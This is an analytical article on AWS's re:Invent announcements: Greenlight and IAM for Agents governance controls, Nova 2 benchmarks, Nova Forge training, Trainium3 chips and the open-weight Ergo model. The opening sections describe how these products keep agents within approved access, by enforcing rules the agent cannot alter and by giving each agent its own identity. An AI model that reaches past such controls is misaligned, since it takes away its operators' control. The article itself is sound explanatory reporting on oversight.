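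An agent starts with no access to any tool or network address. The company decides which connections to allow, and a language model drafts rules from the company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Greenlight then checks the rules for conflicts and for ways the agent could reach something outside its approved access. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, added that the check covers combinations of access that are harmless separately but risky together. Before people approve a rule, they can see which past calls it would have blocked. Greenlight enforces the approved rules outside the agent's software, where the agent can't change them.

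Enforcement can run through the same gateway as AgentCore Policy, which AWS had announced a year earlier. The main advances are in writing the rules and checking how they interact. Greenlight can suggest rules that a company follows but has never written down, which is useful because few companies could list every rule their staff follow. LoanLogics, which sells mortgage-auditing software, wants its agents to follow thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks.

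Garman said the mathematics proves that an agent cannot break a specified rule. The proof covers only the rule as people approved it, and a language model wrote the first draft. If people approve a draft that misses an exception, Greenlight will enforce the mistake. Rules also don't prevent most of the errors in Garman's calculation. An agent can choose the wrong supplier or misread a customer's complaint without breaking any rule, so enforcing the rules improves its chance of success over 1,000 steps only to the extent that its errors are violations.

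Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, presented Greenlight as a way to keep agents from constantly waiting for people. It could reduce the waiting because people would approve rules instead of single actions, but this would take more skill, since a bad rule affects every later action. Garman told AWS's partners, the firms that install its products for customers, that customers "need your help" to put these tools into use. Forrester had made much the same point about policy design a year earlier. Delta Air Lines and several software companies have said they intend to use Greenlight, but there are no results from them yet, and AWS has yet to add support for multiple agents working together.

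AWS also announced "IAM for Agents", named after its system for controlling who may do what. It gives an agent its own identity, which other software can verify cryptographically, so the agent no longer has to borrow an employee's permissions. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) described this too as a preview. Rungta stated the principle in a presentation the night before the keynote: "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions." Of the year's controls, IAM for Agents comes closest to addressing the problem in the Cost Explorer incident. With separate identities, a company can let an engineer delete a production environment but forbid the engineer's agent to do so, and it can tell from its logs which of them acted.

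### The label and the promise of days

Constellation's guess about the name was close. AWS still used "frontier agents" in the spring, but the term does not appear in Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026), which summarises the conference's main announcements. The term had been the centrepiece of the keynote 12 months earlier, but its absence from one summary doesn't prove that AWS has retired it.

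In the developer keynote, AWS applied the word "frontier" to the people using agents rather than to the agents themselves. It promoted "Frontier Engineering", a method in which teams reorganise their code, documentation and checking around agents. 智东西 reported that developers in Amazon's retail business who adopted AI tools but kept their old habits gained 10% to 30%, while teams that changed how they worked released code at a median of four times their earlier rate. The fourfold figure is open to the same doubts as Amazon's earlier figures. The 10% to 30% gain is awkward for AWS because Garman had in 2025 dismissed gains of 10% to 20% as typical of the previous generation of tools.

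The promise that agents could work for days faded in a similar way. AWS repeated it in the spring, but its summary of re:Invent 2026 contains no claim about how long an agent can work. Kiro Crew's round-the-clock operation is the nearest equivalent.

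## Nova 2, Nova Forge and Trainium3

Garman spent the first part of his keynote on chips and AI models, which he presented as the components of a useful agent. An agent calls a model repeatedly as it works, so it needs plenty of cheap computing power and a model that is good at using tools. It also needs information about the company using it. In Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025), Garman said customers kept asking for "a frontier agent or a frontier model that actually just understands my data". To meet these needs, AWS offered the Trainium3 chip, the Nova 2 models and Nova Forge, a service for training a model on a customer's own data.

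The three frontier agents relied less on Amazon's models than this suggests. Kiro's *Available models* gives the launch date of each model in the tool, and every named model launched before the keynote is a version of Anthropic's Claude. Users could also let a setting called Auto choose, which Kiro described as a mix of frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and unnamed "specialized models". In today's autonomous mode, the agent always picks the model, according to Kiro's *Autonomous mode*. Auto could be using a Nova model, but users still couldn't select one in November 2026, when the list included models from OpenAI, xAI and several Chinese companies.

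An Amazon spokesperson said the DevOps Agent used models from Amazon and other companies, according to a CNBC report that Newsio reposted. It is unclear which models the Security Agent used.

The link to Amazon's chips is stronger. Garman said Trainium chips handled all traffic for the latest Claude models on AWS's Bedrock service. If Kiro gets Claude from Bedrock, as seems likely for an AWS product, its coding agent was running Claude on Trainium.

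### Nova 2 against its rivals

Nova 2 Lite, a fast and cheap model for everyday work, and Nova 2 Sonic, a speech-to-speech model, were available on Bedrock at launch. Nova 2 Pro, the most capable of the four, and Nova 2 Omni, which takes in text, images, video and speech and produces text and images, were in preview for Nova Forge subscribers.

Garman said Nova 2 Pro did better than GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at following instructions and using tools, the skills he considered critical for agents. He cited Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models. *Amazon Steps Forward*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports the firm's scores. Nova 2 Pro got 79% on a test of following instructions, against 73% for GPT-5.1. On a simulated test of technical support for a telecoms company, it got 93% and tied for first with Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2 Thinking, which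 Garman left out of his comparison.

His claim was accurate but narrow. On Artificial Analysis's overall index, which then combined ten tests, Nova 2 Pro scored 62 and the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 73. The firm had not yet tested Nova 2 Pro at its highest reasoning setting, so the real gap may have been smaller. But Amazon's own tests don't show a general lead either. Nova 2 Pro matched or beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 10 of 16 tests, Gemini 3 Pro on 8 of 16 and GPT-5.1 on 8 of 18.

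The case for Nova 2 Pro was stronger on price. Running Artificial Analysis's tests cost about $662 with Nova 2 Pro, $817 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $1,201 with Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price*.

Rohit Prasad, then Amazon's AI chief, was more skeptical of such comparisons, saying "None of these benchmarks are real" in Sources' *Amazon's anti-benchmark AI bet* (2025), published on the day of the keynote. He wanted companies to train on the same data and take tests that none of them had seen. That standard is reasonable, but it would also rule out the results Garman showed on stage.

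All these scores are now out of date. By August 2026, Artificial Analysis had dropped the two tests on which Nova 2 Pro had done best from its index and added harder ones. With reasoning switched off, the model had scored 42 on the old index. Artificial Analysis' *Nova 2.0 Pro Preview (Non-reasoning)* gives it an estimated 10 on the new one. The score fell because the tests changed, not because the model got worse, and Amazon had not released a stronger Pro.

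Nova 2 Pro may never have gone on general sale. In July 2026, the edition of AWS's *Models at a glance* for European customers listed Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2 Sonic and a newer Nova 2.5 Sonic on Bedrock, but neither Pro nor Omni. Artificial Analysis still labelled Pro a preview in November. Amazon was most competitive in speech. Sonic came second on a test of 1,000 complex audio questions at launch, and it was the only Nova 2 model on the AWS list with a successor.

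The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Nova had less than 5% of the corporate market for language models before the launch. The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that about 50,000 customers had tried or adopted Nova 2 by mid-2026, when Amazon conceded that its models trailed the leaders. Analysts at theCUBE Research had argued in SiliconANGLE's *Worker-bee AGI* (2025) that AWS was deliberately avoiding direct competition over the most advanced models in favour of practical agents and models that customers could adapt. Their interpretation fits Lite and Forge, but it fits Pro less well because Garman had compared Pro with the strongest models of the day.

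### Why late training can erase earlier skills

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, and every error leads to a small change in the weights. Through these changes, the model picks up language, facts and some ability to reason. Fine-tuning comes later and uses far fewer examples, usually of the kind of answer the developer wants.

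A company that wants a model with knowledge of its business has several options. It can look up relevant documents and include them with each question. This works well, but Garman said it "only goes so far". It can also train a model from scratch, which may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most companies that go beyond looking up documents take a finished model with public weights and fine-tune it.

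Fine-tuning can damage a model's existing skills because old and new skills share the same weights. If a manufacturer trains a finished model only on its engineering reports, each change makes the model better at predicting those reports. Nothing in the training data corrects the model when the same change damages its arithmetic or its ability to follow instructions. Researchers call this loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting. The manufacturer can limit the damage by making smaller changes, but the model will then learn less. Garman compared training a finished model on new material to learning a new language late in life.

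### How Nova Forge works

Forge gives customers checkpoints, copies of a Nova model that Amazon saved partway through training. This lets them add their data earlier, while training is still making large changes to the weights. They also mix their data with material Amazon selected, so that training continues to cover general skills as well as the new subject.

Garman's example was a hardware manufacturer with several hundred gigabytes of past designs, failure records and review notes. The manufacturer starts from a copy of Nova 2 Lite that is 80% through pre-training, blends its own data with Amazon's, and runs AWS's ready-made training procedure for the remaining 20%. It can then refine the model by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training favours the high-scoring ones. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* explains that the scoring program can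 run on the customer's own systems, so a manufacturer could use its own simulator. The manufacturer loads the finished model, which AWS calls a "Novella", into Bedrock, where its engineers can ask for the pros and cons of two designs and get an answer that reflects the company's past failures and the limits of its factories.

Garman did not say how much of the mixture should be the customer's data. Too little would teach the model too little about the business, and too much would bring back the forgetting. VentureBeat's *With Nova Forge AWS gives companies a path to build foundation-class models* reported that AWS said models would not lose their basic abilities. AWS's own launch post made the weaker, more believable claim that mixing "significantly reduces" the loss.

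Forge costs $100,000 a year. The fee does not cover the computing power for training or help from Amazon's engineers, so the total cost of building a model is higher.

### What customers got from Forge

Reddit's moderation model is the best match for Garman's argument. Reddit had tried fine-tuning existing models and then running several models for different kinds of harm, but neither approach was accurate enough. With Forge, it added its own data during pre-training. According to Garman, the resulting model was the first to meet Reddit's targets for accuracy and cost. Chris Slowe, Reddit's chief technology officer, said it was replacing "a number of different models" with one. Neither gave the targets or scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was.

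John Kodera, Sony's chief digital officer, said on stage that a fine-tuned Nova 2 Lite did better than baseline models at tasks such as keeping its answers grounded in documents, but he gave no figures. Sony also hopes for a 100x efficiency gain in its compliance reviews, which it still described as a goal in AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*, a product page from late 2026.

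The same page gives results from two customers. GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, trained Nova 2 Lite on its private code in two stages. The model then beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 percentage points at producing equivalent function calls and by 16 points at writing new code. Nimbus Therapeutics, a drug developer, reported that its version beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 20% to 50% at predicting the properties of molecules.

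These are real gains, but the comparison favours Forge. Claude had never seen GlobalFoundries' private code, so a model trained on it had an advantage. A customer deciding whether to pay $100,000 needs to know whether Forge beats ordinary fine-tuning of a free model on the same data. An example on AWS's page suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can be effective. Exowatt, an energy company, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a small model with public weights, and the tuned model overtook two Claude models at analysing energy markets. Sony and Nimbus also described fine-tuning, so their results provide little evidence about the benefit of starting from an early checkpoint.

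There is little independent evidence on Nova Forge. In Trilogy AI's *[Opinion] Is Nova Forge worth it?*, an engineer asked whether the fee paid for better technology or for convenience, but he was working from the specification and had not bought the service. In a small test, he had the older Nova Lite write exam-style questions. With a few examples in the prompt and no training, every output was in the right format. This shows only that some jobs don't need Forge, since getting the format right is much easier than learning a new field.

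Analysts mostly liked the idea of Nova Forge. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) said Forge stood out among the season's model releases for its focus on custom models. The Batch called it "exciting and significantly different" from what Amazon's competitors offered, and disclosed that Andrew Ng, who founded the newsletter's publisher, sits on Amazon's board. Constellation Research's *AWS launches Amazon Nova Forge, Nova 2 Omni* agreed with AWS that off-the-shelf models are inaccurate in many business uses.

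A customer who builds a Novella cannot easily leave AWS. AWS promises that "every model you build stays yours", but Nova's weights are closed, and AWS describes running the finished models only on its own services. A company that moved to another cloud would keep its data but would probably have to train a new model.

Forge started in one AWS region and was available in several by September 2026. Amazon's figure of 50,000 customers covers all of Nova 2, and most of them had no reason to pay for Forge. By December, AWS was offering Forge alongside tools for adapting Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen, which suggests many customers preferred to start from models they could download.

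### Trainium3: faster chips and more of them

AWS designs its own AI chips to lower its costs and depend less on Nvidia, the dominant supplier. Trainium chips are used both to train models and for inference, which means running trained models to produce answers. Garman said they already handled most of the inference on Bedrock.

An UltraServer links many of these chips so that they work as one machine. The largest Trainium3 version has 144 chips and delivers 362 petaflops (362 quadrillion operations a second), or about 2.5 petaflops per chip. These figures are for 8-bit precision, a compact number format that trades some accuracy for speed.

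Garman said the new machine had 4.4 times the computing power of the previous one, which implies about 82 petaflops for the older machine, or about 1.3 for each of its 64 Trainium2 chips. The new machine has 2.25 times as many chips, and each is a little less than twice as fast, so slightly more than half of the improvement came from adding chips. Linking them is still an achievement, because a large model runs better on one tightly connected system than on several loosely connected ones. But a customer who pays by the chip should expect only about twice the raw speed from each one.

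Amazon (2025) also promised three times the throughput per chip. Neither raw speed nor memory accounts for all of that gain, since memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can fetch data) rose only about 1.7-fold per chip. The rest presumably came from better software and connections between chips.

Reports of the energy savings differ widely. The Decoder reported a 40% improvement, Amazon's launch summary gave a fourfold improvement, and Garman said the machine produced five times as many tokens per megawatt. These figures probably measure different things.

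Garman's figure is the clearest. AWS ran GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, on both generations and measured the output per unit of power, with each user getting answers at the same speed. The 40% figure is more plausible as a gain in raw computation per watt. With 4.4 times the computation, the new machine would then use about three times as much power as the old one, or 1.4 times as much per chip. If the fourfold figure also measured raw computation, each chip would use half as much power as its predecessor while working almost twice as fast. That would be an extraordinary jump in one generation, so Amazon's fourfold figure more likely describes useful output, as Garman's does.

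For a company running agents, tokens per megawatt is the more useful measure, though the result will vary with the model and the response speed. All three figures compare Trainium3 with Amazon's previous chip, so they don't support Garman's claim that it had the "industry's best price performance", which would need a comparison with Nvidia. Amazon did give one such example, from the video company Decart, which generated video four times faster on Trainium than on graphics chips, at half the cost. The Decoder saw Amazon's plan to let Trainium4 connect directly to Nvidia's chips as a sign of Nvidia's strength.

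Anthropic is by far Trainium's most important customer. In April 2026, it signed a deal for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity on Trainium chips and pledged to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years, according to The Next Web. Amazon in turn agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic. The deal is good evidence that Trainium can run leading models, because a company would be unlikely to commit its main product to chips that didn't work. It is weaker evidence that Trainium would win customers on price alone, because Amazon was also financing Anthropic.

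### Ergo and Trainium3SR

At re:Invent 2026, Amazon changed its approach to models by releasing Ergo, a model for coding and agents whose weights anyone can download. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights but uses only 55 billion for each token, which keeps running costs down, according to *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026). Developers can use it in Kiro, whose model menu had not included Nova.

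Amazon was more candid in a long table of results (Amazon, 2026) than in the Nova 2 comparisons. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Ergo on eight of the nine public tests. Ergo beat Kimi on all three of Amazon's internal tests, which use tasks from Amazon's businesses. Amazon kept those tasks out of Ergo's training, much as Prasad had recommended, but outsiders can't check the results. A model built at Amazon may also simply suit Amazon's kind of work.

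On the internal coding test, Ergo solved 65% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85%. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) put Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus's. At that price, a company could afford to have Ergo retry failed tasks when a program can check the answer. The gap was much wider on very long tasks, the kind Garman had in mind for frontier agents. Ergo completed about 21% of those, against 60% for Opus 5.5 and 73% for Claude Fable 5.2.

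Ergo's open weights remove the main restriction of a Novella, since a customer can adapt the model and run the result elsewhere. That may take some work at first because Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), was unsure how easily companies would get it running on other hardware.

Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* that Amazon designed Ergo together with Trainium3SR, a system that pairs Trainium3 with a second chip based on SRAM, a very fast type of memory. A model has to fetch weights from memory for every token it writes, so faster memory speeds up its answers. Ergo normally produces more than 400 tokens a second on Bedrock. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that it reaches 2,200 on Trainium3SR.

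At those speeds, an agent writing a million tokens one after another would need about 8 minutes instead of 42. It would still have to wait for tests to run and for people to answer its questions. The fast version is in limited preview, and Amazon has not announced a price.
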